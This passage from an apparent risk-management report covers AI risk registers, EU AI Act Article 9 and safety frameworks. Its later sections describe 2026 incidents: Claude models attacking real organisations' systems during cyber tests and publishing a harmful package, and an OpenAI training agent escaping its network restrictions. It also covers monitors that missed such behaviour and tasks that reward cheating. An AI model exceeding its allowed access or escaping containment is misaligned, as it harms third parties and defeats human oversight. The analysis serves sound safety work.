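If each part has its own owner, the three managers could each finish their own job while the chance of a deletion stayed too high, and none of them would be responsible for noticing. In an article on critical controls in mining, Jim Joy describes a model in which each priority "unwanted event" has an owner. The invented company could likewise appoint one owner for the deletion as a whole, with the three managers reporting to that person.

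### Comparing the measures

The company can't necessarily afford everything in the table. Suppose it has these four options:

| Measure | Cost a year | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tested backup | €50,000 | Fails one time in ten |
| Approval step | €150,000 | Fails one time in ten |
| Task templates | €40,000 | Cut unclear tasks from 50% to 10% |
| Limits on write access | €100,000 | Leave only 10% of tasks able to change live data |

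All of these figures are invented. The templates would reduce the number of destructive commands from 10 a year to 3.6:

10,000 × (0.1 × 0.18% + 0.9 × 0.02%) = 3.6

With the access limits, only 1,000 tasks a year could do any damage, so the database would carry out one destructive command a year. This assumes that those 1,000 tasks are no riskier than the others.

The total cost of a plan is what the company spends on the measures plus the loss it should still expect, using the same formula as before. With four measures there are 16 possible plans, including doing nothing. These are eight of them:

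| Plan | Spending | Expected loss | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0 | €2,000,000 | €2,000,000 |
| All four measures | €340,000 | €720 | €340,720 |
| Backup alone | €50,000 | €200,000 | €250,000 |
| Backup and approval step | €200,000 | €20,000 | €220,000 |
| Templates and access limits | €140,000 | €72,000 | €212,000 |
| Backup, templates and access limits | €190,000 | €7,200 | €197,200 |
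| Backup and access limits | €150,000 | €20,000 | €170,000 |
| Backup and templates | €90,000 | €72,000 | €162,000 |

The other eight all cost more than €245,000.

On the original flat list, "nobody has to approve destructive commands" and "there is no tested backup" each had an obvious remedy. A team that funded both remedies would pay €220,000 a year in total, which is far better than doing nothing but €58,000 more than it would pay with the backup and the templates. Once the company has the backup and the templates, the approval step would save only another €64,800 a year and cost €150,000.

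A careful team could also have found the cheapest plan from the flat list, since the unclear instructions were on it. Sorting the list shows that all four measures reduce the same loss, so the team can compare them. The team still needs the estimates to calculate which plan is cheapest, and Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates can't support decisions that trade risks against costs.

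#### If the templates don't work as well as planned

Which plan is cheapest depends on whether staff use the templates. If they ignore many of them and 40% of tasks remain unclear, the agent would send 8.4 destructive commands a year. The backup with templates would then cost €258,000, and the backup with access limits would be the cheapest plan at €170,000. The two plans cost the same when 12.5% of tasks are unclear, so the plan with templates is cheaper only if they work almost as well as the company hopes.

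The access limits could also be less effective than expected, because the tasks that keep their access are the ones that change data, and these may produce more than their share of destructive commands. But the backup with access limits would still work better than the backup with the approval step as long as the agent could carry out fewer than 3.5 destructive commands a year.

The €8,000 difference between the two cheapest plans is also smaller than some of the costs the table leaves out. The company would have to restore its database about three times a year with the templates, but only about once a year with the access limits. If each restoration cost more than about €3,400 in staff time and missed deliveries, the access limits would be cheaper. They would also reduce permanent losses from about one every three years to one every ten.

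The backup with access limits therefore looks like the better choice, provided that the €100,000 includes the cost of any work the agent can no longer do. The company could start with the templates, which are cheap, and measure the share of unclear tasks before paying for the limits. But it would rely on the backup in the meantime, so it should test the backup first.

### The order of measures in the EU AI Act

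Some organisations will not be free to choose the cheapest plan, because Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets out how providers of high-risk AI systems must manage risk. A provider is an organisation that develops a system and sells it or uses it under its own name. The invented company's agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, but a model that a bank develops to decide whether to lend to individuals does.

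The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, lists three kinds of measure:

1. The provider eliminates or reduces risks through the system's design and development, as far as this is technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, it adds mitigation and control measures for risks that it can't eliminate.
3. It gives information to deployers, the organisations that use the system, and trains them where appropriate.

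In the bank's case, the first step might be to retrain the model without the past decisions that disadvantaged an ethnic group. The second might be to compare rejection rates across groups every week and suspend automatic rejections if a gap appears. The third might be to teach loan officers which applicants the model tends to misjudge.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 uses a similar order. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the order is based on how long each kind of protection is likely to last. A safe design tends to stay safe, but protective devices can fail or be bypassed, and people may not follow instructions.

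The first step deals mainly with hazards and the second with missing safeguards. No step is devoted to drivers, though Article 9 tells providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect deployers to have, and a lack of any of these is a driver. A task template could belong to the first step if the software rejected any task with an empty field, or to the third if it were only written advice. The software check would probably work for longer than the advice.

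The same article requires both the residual risk "associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. A provider can hardly show this if its register lists "lack of oversight" as a hazard, because that entry does not name an event.

If the invented company followed this order, it would consider the access limits before the approval step or the backup. The clause on design mentions technical feasibility but not cost, so a provider couldn't easily skip a feasible design change because templates were €8,000 cheaper. The order is sensible in this example because the access limits are also less fragile. It could lead to a worse result if a design change cost millions and a cheap safeguard worked nearly as well, although another paragraph of the article calls for an "appropriate balance" in implementing the measures.

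The order also works less well for general-purpose models, because changes to their design may not last. Ziosi and colleagues report evidence that filtering the training data can keep a model from learning some complex scientific knowledge but does less to remove simpler tendencies, such as producing toxic text. "Unlearning" methods suppress a dangerous skill in a trained model in most situations, but determined users can bring it back. A developer should therefore record such a skill as removed only after capable testers have tried and failed to recover it.

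#### When the duty applies

Article 9 does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but left the wording of Article 9 alone. The new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 9 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
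| AI in products that EU safety laws listed in Annex I already cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers said the reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026.

Systems already in use by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that introduced its loan model in November 2027 and never significantly changed the design could avoid the duty indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding systems that work, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and put off improvements afterwards.

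### Indicators for risks and for safeguards

Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against measures and probability thresholds they have set in advance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose such thresholds. The method is intended for developers of the most capable models but would suit smaller systems too.

The plan starts with a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk the developer will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity over a period of time. The developer then chooses two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills, measures how high the risk is. A key control indicator, such as how often users get around the safeguards, measures how well those safeguards work.

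The developer sets a rule that if the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a matching level. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must have a specified level of security against theft. The aim is to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If the developer can't provide that security, it has to pause development until it can.

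Any two of the three values determine the third. The invented company could use this to monitor whether its templates are working. Suppose it chooses the backup and templates and will accept an average of two permanent losses every five years, or 0.4 a year. The risk indicator is the share of unclear tasks, and the control indicator is how often the backup fails in trials.

| Share of unclear tasks | Destructive commands a year | Highest acceptable failure rate for the backup |
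|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 4 | 1 in 10 |
| 25% | 6 | 1 in 15 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 in 25 |

If the unclear share rose to 25%, the company would have to improve the backup or suspend the agent's access. Telling a failure rate of 1 in 10 from one of 1 in 15 would take hundreds of trial restorations, so bringing the unclear share back down might be easier.

This method needs a risk indicator that tracks a hazard or a driver and a separate control indicator that tracks a safeguard, because a number that mixed them would be hard to act on. One of the control indicators that Campos and colleagues suggest does mix them. It counts the interactions each month that involve a successful jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules. The count would fall if the safeguards improved, but also if fewer people attempted jailbreaks. The share of attempts that succeed would measure the safeguards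 better, although the developer would have to detect the failed attempts as well.

Campos and colleagues also want the control indicator to summarise the combined effect of several measures. A developer can then decide how much protection it needs before choosing the measures. It has to test the measures together to get the indicator's value, because they may share a weakness.

Under this proposal, each entry in the risk register would have an owner, the levels of risk before and after mitigation, both indicators, the rule that links them and an action plan. An engineer could then see from the entry when a change in the model calls for stronger safeguards.

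The hardest part is connecting a test score to a probability of harm, which Campos and colleagues accept is difficult with current methods. Many developers also haven't stated their risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published safety policies of twelve companies, and all of them got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Several researchers worked on both papers, and the scoring criteria come from Campos and colleagues' paper, so the low scores partly reflect these researchers' own view of good practice. But without a stated tolerance, nobody can tell whether the pair of thresholds a company chooses is strict enough.

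### Drivers that no single owner controls

The manager in charge of the templates can change how staff describe tasks, but nobody at an AI developer can end the competition with other developers. A plan entry assigning someone that job would never be closed. Article 9 avoids this problem by covering only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This is fair to the provider but leaves out some of the most important risk drivers.

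A company cannot remove a risk driver like competition, but it can protect what competition mainly threatens, which is the safety test before a release. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the risk work during planning, before the final training run, to avoid the pressure of a release date. The developer would set its thresholds and start building safeguards while there was still time to do it properly. This would not slow competitors, but it would make a late decision to skip a test harder to justify.

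Campos and colleagues also recommend a senior executive who challenges risk decisions without being responsible for any of the risks. Such a person has less reason to drop an objection to meet a release date. In the evaluation of the twelve companies, the median score for having this role was 0%. The scores are based on published documents, so some companies may have such an executive without mentioning it.

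The same evaluation found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so their standard can fall whenever a competitor's does. A fixed risk tolerance would prevent this, but a company might sometimes lose customers to a less careful rival.

A developer can't control some risk drivers, but it can monitor them. Campos and colleagues suggest external risk indicators, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. If criminals become more skilled at using models, the developer needs stronger safeguards even if its own model hasn't changed.

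For the rest, a company can pass information to a regulator or an industry body that has more influence. The register should name who should act and what the company will do in the meantime. Having informed the regulator would be poor proof that the action is complete. Ziosi and colleagues point out that documentation doesn't reduce risk directly, and they cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to a visible response.

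### A lighter version for small organisations

In a company with five employees, the same person may write the agent's instructions, run the database and decide what the agent can access, so a column for separate owners would contain one name. The company probably doesn't know its failure rates either, so it couldn't compare 16 plans with any confidence. Debating whether the agent's autonomy is a hazard or a driver also takes time that could be spent testing the backup.

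Under EU rules, small and medium-sized providers will be able to use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and they can scale their quality management effort to their size. They must still provide the same level of protection, and Article 9 has no shorter procedure for them. However, any provider can combine the work under Article 9 with risk procedures that other EU laws already require.

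The objection is a good reason not to ask every organisation for bow-tie diagrams and paired indicators. It is a weaker reason to keep a mixed list, because the basic separation needs only two extra columns, one for the type of item and one for links between items:

| No. | Item | Type | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent might delete live records, and customers would lose them permanently | Risk | |
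| 2 | The second agent might pay the wrong supplier, and the company would lose the money | Risk | |
| 3 | The first agent can change live data | Hazard | 1 |
| 4 | The second agent can make payments | Hazard | 2 |
| 5 | Staff write unclear instructions, especially in busy months | Driver | 1, 2 |
| 6 | Nobody has to approve destructive commands | Missing safeguard | 1 |
| 7 | There is no tested backup | Missing safeguard | 1 |

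Only the rows marked "risk" in the list should get a likelihood and a severity, and every other row should link to at least one risk. Someone who adds "lack of human oversight" would then have to say which risk it affects, and would probably describe it more precisely in doing so.

A director who wants a ranking can filter the list to show two risks instead of seven. The person responsible for the deletion risk can filter it by the number 1 to see everything the company could change. The links also show that unclear instructions affect both agents, so clarifying them might be worth more than was calculated for the deletion alone.

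If the team can't agree on whether something is a driver or a missing safeguard, it can record both labels. The choice matters little because neither type gets a score. Deciding whether a row is a risk matters much more, and the team can usually settle that by asking whether the row describes something anyone could investigate after it happened.

This version leaves out a good deal, including whether a safeguard would act before or after the deletion and whether two safeguards could fail for the same reason. A short note beside the row can cover either point. When the company has to choose between two expensive measures, it can do the full calculation for that one risk only.

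## What developers, laboratories and incidents show

An experiment could test whether teams make better plans when they record hazards, triggers, drivers and safeguards separately. A researcher could give twenty teams the same description of an AI agent and ask half of them to use this method and the other half to write a plain list of risks. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used could count the routes to harm that each plan missed and add up the money budgeted for preventing the same loss twice.

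The fertiliser plant study that Leveson cites compared two teams, but both used a structured method. The study of developers described next had no comparison group. Scores for companies' safety policies measure what the companies have published, and incident reports can't show what a better register would have changed. This evidence can show where separating risks, risk drivers and missing safeguards helps to explain a plan or an accident, but not how many accidents the separation prevents.

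### Developers who drew their own bow-ties

For *The Perils of Agency*, researchers interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had dealt with the risks of an AI agent intended for users outside the team. Each developer first answered a questionnaire on which risks from a published list were relevant to the product. The researchers picked five of these relevant risks at random, and the developer ranked them during an hour-long call. The developer then chose one that the team had already tried to reduce, put it in the middle of a bow-tie diagram, and added its causes and consequences, with the safeguards for each.

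The developers chose from a list that mixed different kinds of entries. "Unauthorized use" is an event, "Lack of AI agent transparency" is usually a driver, and "Incomplete AI agent evaluation" is a missing safeguard. At least eight developers included incomplete evaluation among their five choices. Anyone who put it in the middle of the bow-tie diagram would have been looking for safeguards against incomplete testing, a confusion the diagram's rules are meant to prevent.

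The researchers gave agent errors, tool failures and unexpected user behaviour as examples of causes. They analysed the safeguards but did not count the causes, so we can't tell how often developers drew a missing safeguard as a trigger. The safeguard counts are more useful. The last column below applies this report's terms.

| What developers did | Developers who described it | Part it mainly acts on |
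|---|---|---|
| Replaced the agent's free choice with fixed steps or answers | 15 | Hazard |
| Limited the tools it could use, or made its actions reversible | 8 | Hazard; reversibility is a limiting safeguard |
| Helped users state what they wanted | 6 | Driver |
| Asked a person to approve or change the agent's actions | 7 | Safeguard |
| Checked the agent's actions and results | 14 | Safeguard |
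| Filtered the data going in and out | 11 | Safeguard |

These results show that developers act on all three parts even when not asked to sort anything. They aren't adoption rates, because each developer drew only one risk and may have used other measures elsewhere.

The risk driver in the table is the same as the one at the invented company. One team's agent rewrites a vague request, such as writing a policy to protect someone's data, as a series of steps before acting on it. This serves the same purpose as the task templates without relying on busy staff to fill them in, although the rewriting could introduce mistakes.

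Developers commonly limited the hazard but disliked the effect on their products. Twelve described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance, and one said that an agent becomes less valuable the more its tools are limited. Safety engineers try to remove the hazard first, but customers often pay for an agent because of the same capabilities that make it hazardous.

The gaps the developers described were mostly in the safeguards. Seventeen worried that their safeguards behaved inconsistently, since many were themselves built on language models. One called such a check "another point of failure". Thirteen said mature safeguards for agents didn't exist yet, and ten struggled to assess the risk, for example because a client couldn't supply enough realistic cases to test on.

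Fifteen developers also described risks in parts of the system that they didn't control. One team depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's builders didn't consider a priority. If a register listed the flaw under the event it could lead to, whoever owned that event would at least know whom to press for a fix.

In the ranking exercise, developers considered both how bad the consequences would be and how ready they were to prevent them. One developer ranked leaks of confidential data highly because nobody fully understood how to stop them, while another worried less about a type of error that the team believed it had fixed. This is a reasonable way to rank residual risk, but a reader who sees only the order can't tell whether an item is near the top because the harm would be severe or because a safeguard is missing.

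All 35 developers worked for IBM, and the researchers recruited people who already had experience dealing with these risks, so other developers may well be less aware of them. Three of the people who analysed the interviews also worked for IBM, although they developed the themes with colleagues from outside the company.

### What companies' safety frameworks cover

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of highly capable models explains how it will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

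The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing them | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as oversight and audits | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could therefore score three times the median by adopting its competitors' best practices. Governance scores could rise the most this way, perhaps because companies can borrow audits and oversight from other industries. For analysing AI risk, even the best practices combined score only 39%.

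Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. They mainly work from fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

According to the evaluation, measures against loss of control are "vastly underdeveloped", and companies typically describe open research questions instead. In a register, loss of control would be a named hazard with an empty safeguards column. Separating the columns makes this gap easy to see, but it doesn't help much if nobody knows which safeguards to list.

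Companies get credit in these scores for a written commitment, whatever its quality, and the scoring involves judgement. The scores don't measure whether a framework separates hazards from safeguards, so they can't be used to show that companies separating the two manage risk better.

Ziosi and colleagues found that many of these frameworks concentrate on capabilities, such as the ability to help with weapons, and on propensities, such as a tendency to undermine safeguards. The frameworks are less systematic about affordances and the setting in which a model runs. The same model can be nearly harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous on one with an open connection, so a company that measures only the model could miss the difference. In 2026, two leading developers had incidents that depended on this difference.

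### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests how well they can break into computers. In a typical exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to get a hidden piece of information from another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the model reached real targets. The instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment had an open internet connection that neither company knew about.

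Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. In one, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model got into a database of live records. In another, a model published a harmful software package, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the third, the model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

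The incidents can be sorted like this:

| Part | In Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A model that can break into computers and is able to reach the internet |
| Trigger | The model attacks a real system while trying to complete its exercise |
| Event | It gains entry to an outside organisation's systems |
| Harm | Exposed passwords and user data, and deleted records |
| Drivers | Instructions that set no limits on where to look; a fictional target with a real company's name; targets that the model couldn't reach |
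| Missing safeguards | Working isolation from the internet; a check of that isolation before the tests; live monitoring |

The misconfiguration was necessary for the incident but was not its trigger, because an open connection harms nobody if the model stays within its exercise. A separate incident supports this reading. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access during its own tests, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. A register that listed only "misconfigured test environment" would not have covered that case.

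Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do. That is a defensible choice, but it meant that isolation had to replace several safeguards. Anthropic later admitted that it had been relying largely on this single layer, which a bow-tie diagram would have shown as one box between the trigger and the event.

#### Whether the model or the set-up was at fault

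Anthropic changed its account of what caused the incidents. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developers don't want. The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, and they seemed to act accordingly. In September, Anthropic concluded that two kinds of misalignment had contributed. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they had pursued their task recklessly.

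The change rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a point in the original record, altered what it could see, and checked whether it behaved differently. When they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the harmful package, hardly changed its behaviour when they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

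These experiments come close to comparing event rates with and without a driver. They suggest that unclear limits were an important driver for one model and a weaker one for the other, so better instructions alone would have helped the first model more than the second. However, the comparison covers only a few incidents, and a model may behave differently in a reconstruction.

Recklessness is hard to classify because it is a property of the model, and so could be part of the hazard, but it also makes the trigger more frequent, as a driver does. Including it in the register matters more than how it is labelled. Under the July account, the entry could have been closed once the isolation was repaired, whereas the September account also requires work on the model's training. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, which is compatible with both accounts.

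Anthropic also singled out a different incident in each report. In July, it identified the entry into the live database as having the most serious impact, which is a judgement about harm that occurred. In September, it was most concerned about the harmful package because of how the model had behaved, which is a judgement about a hazard that could cause more harm later. Both judgements are useful, but a register that put them in one severity column would confuse past harm with future hazard.

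#### What each later measure addressed

Anthropic's August report describes its response, which included new requirements for outside testers:

| Measure | Part it addressed |
|---|---|
| Pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Hazard, while the pause lasted |
| No internet access by default, and a check before every test | Missing safeguard |
| Live monitoring that can end a test and alert a person | Missing safeguard |
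| Instructions that state what is off limits | Driver |
| Confirming that each exercise has a solution | Driver |
| Repairing training tasks that reward cheating | Hazard or driver |

It is debatable whether the instructions are a safeguard. Anthropic counts them as a layer of defence, but a written limit can't stop a model that ignores it, and the IBM developers had the same complaint about rules written into their agents' instructions. It seems better to record clear instructions as a response to a driver and look for a safeguard elsewhere. Anthropic also now recommends telling a model that it should not use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access. If the isolation fails, a model that was told it has no access has a reason to treat a real system as part of the simulation.

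Anthropic's tests of its new monitors on the old records show why safeguards should be independent of the risk drivers they guard against. Monitors that could block actions as they happened caught the behaviour reliably. Another type, which reviewed a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The bias that helped cause the attack would therefore also have made this safeguard fail.

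The evidence for the training measure is mixed. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that all allowed cheating, and in simulations the model would attack outside systems. Before this training, the model misbehaved less, which supports treating flawed tasks as a driver. But Anthropic found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, and such reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined.

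In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Even if those rates held outside the laboratory, 30% would be far too high for a company to rely on the model's behaviour alone.

### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI had a similar problem during training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), a news agency report that quotes the company's incident report, describes a research agent that was learning to search for information. The agent was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet.

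OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It planned to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further.

Here the hazard was a capable agent that could send requests to other computers. The trigger was the agent trying a route out of its restricted environment, and the event was its contact with the live internet. The network filter was in place but had a gap, so it was an unfit safeguard. The search task may have been a driver, because an agent that gets credit for finding information has a reason to try every available source. This is an inference from the task, and OpenAI has not established it.

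The choice of event is debatable. For the team responsible for containment, the event is the agent reaching the internet, which happened whether or not the agent did anything harmful there. For an outside company, the event would be the agent entering its systems, and OpenAI's containment would be one of the safeguards against that. The second view fits the Anthropic incidents better, but a developer has good reason to use the first because it can then investigate an escape before anyone outside gets hurt.

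The pause dealt with the hazard by taking the most capable models out of use, but it couldn't last, because a company that develops models has to train them. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that when OpenAI resumed, it had tightened its security and barred internet access for training its most advanced models. The ban limits the hazard for a run that previously used the live internet, but the run that caused the pause was never supposed to have access, so only the repair of the filter made a difference there.

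OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is mainly a limiting safeguard, although it could prevent an event if someone noticed the attempt early enough. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to detect a problem. A register should also record that time, because a fast stop is of little use if the alert comes an hour late. OpenAI designed the system to stop model output if it fails, which removes one way the safeguard could be missing without anyone noticing.

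OpenAI also wants developers to document their safety arguments before continuing a major training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats a full safety case, as rigorous as those expected in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal the company has not yet reached. Such a document can show which safeguards a plan depends on, though it does not directly reduce the risk.

The September incident is a small test of that idea. OpenAI already had a safety case for the run, which assumed that the agent couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Because the company had written these assumptions down separately, it could say afterwards that the first was wrong. But writing it down had not led anyone to find the gap beforehand. OpenAI now has its strongest models test the containment continually, so it has a better chance of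 finding the next gap before an agent in training does.
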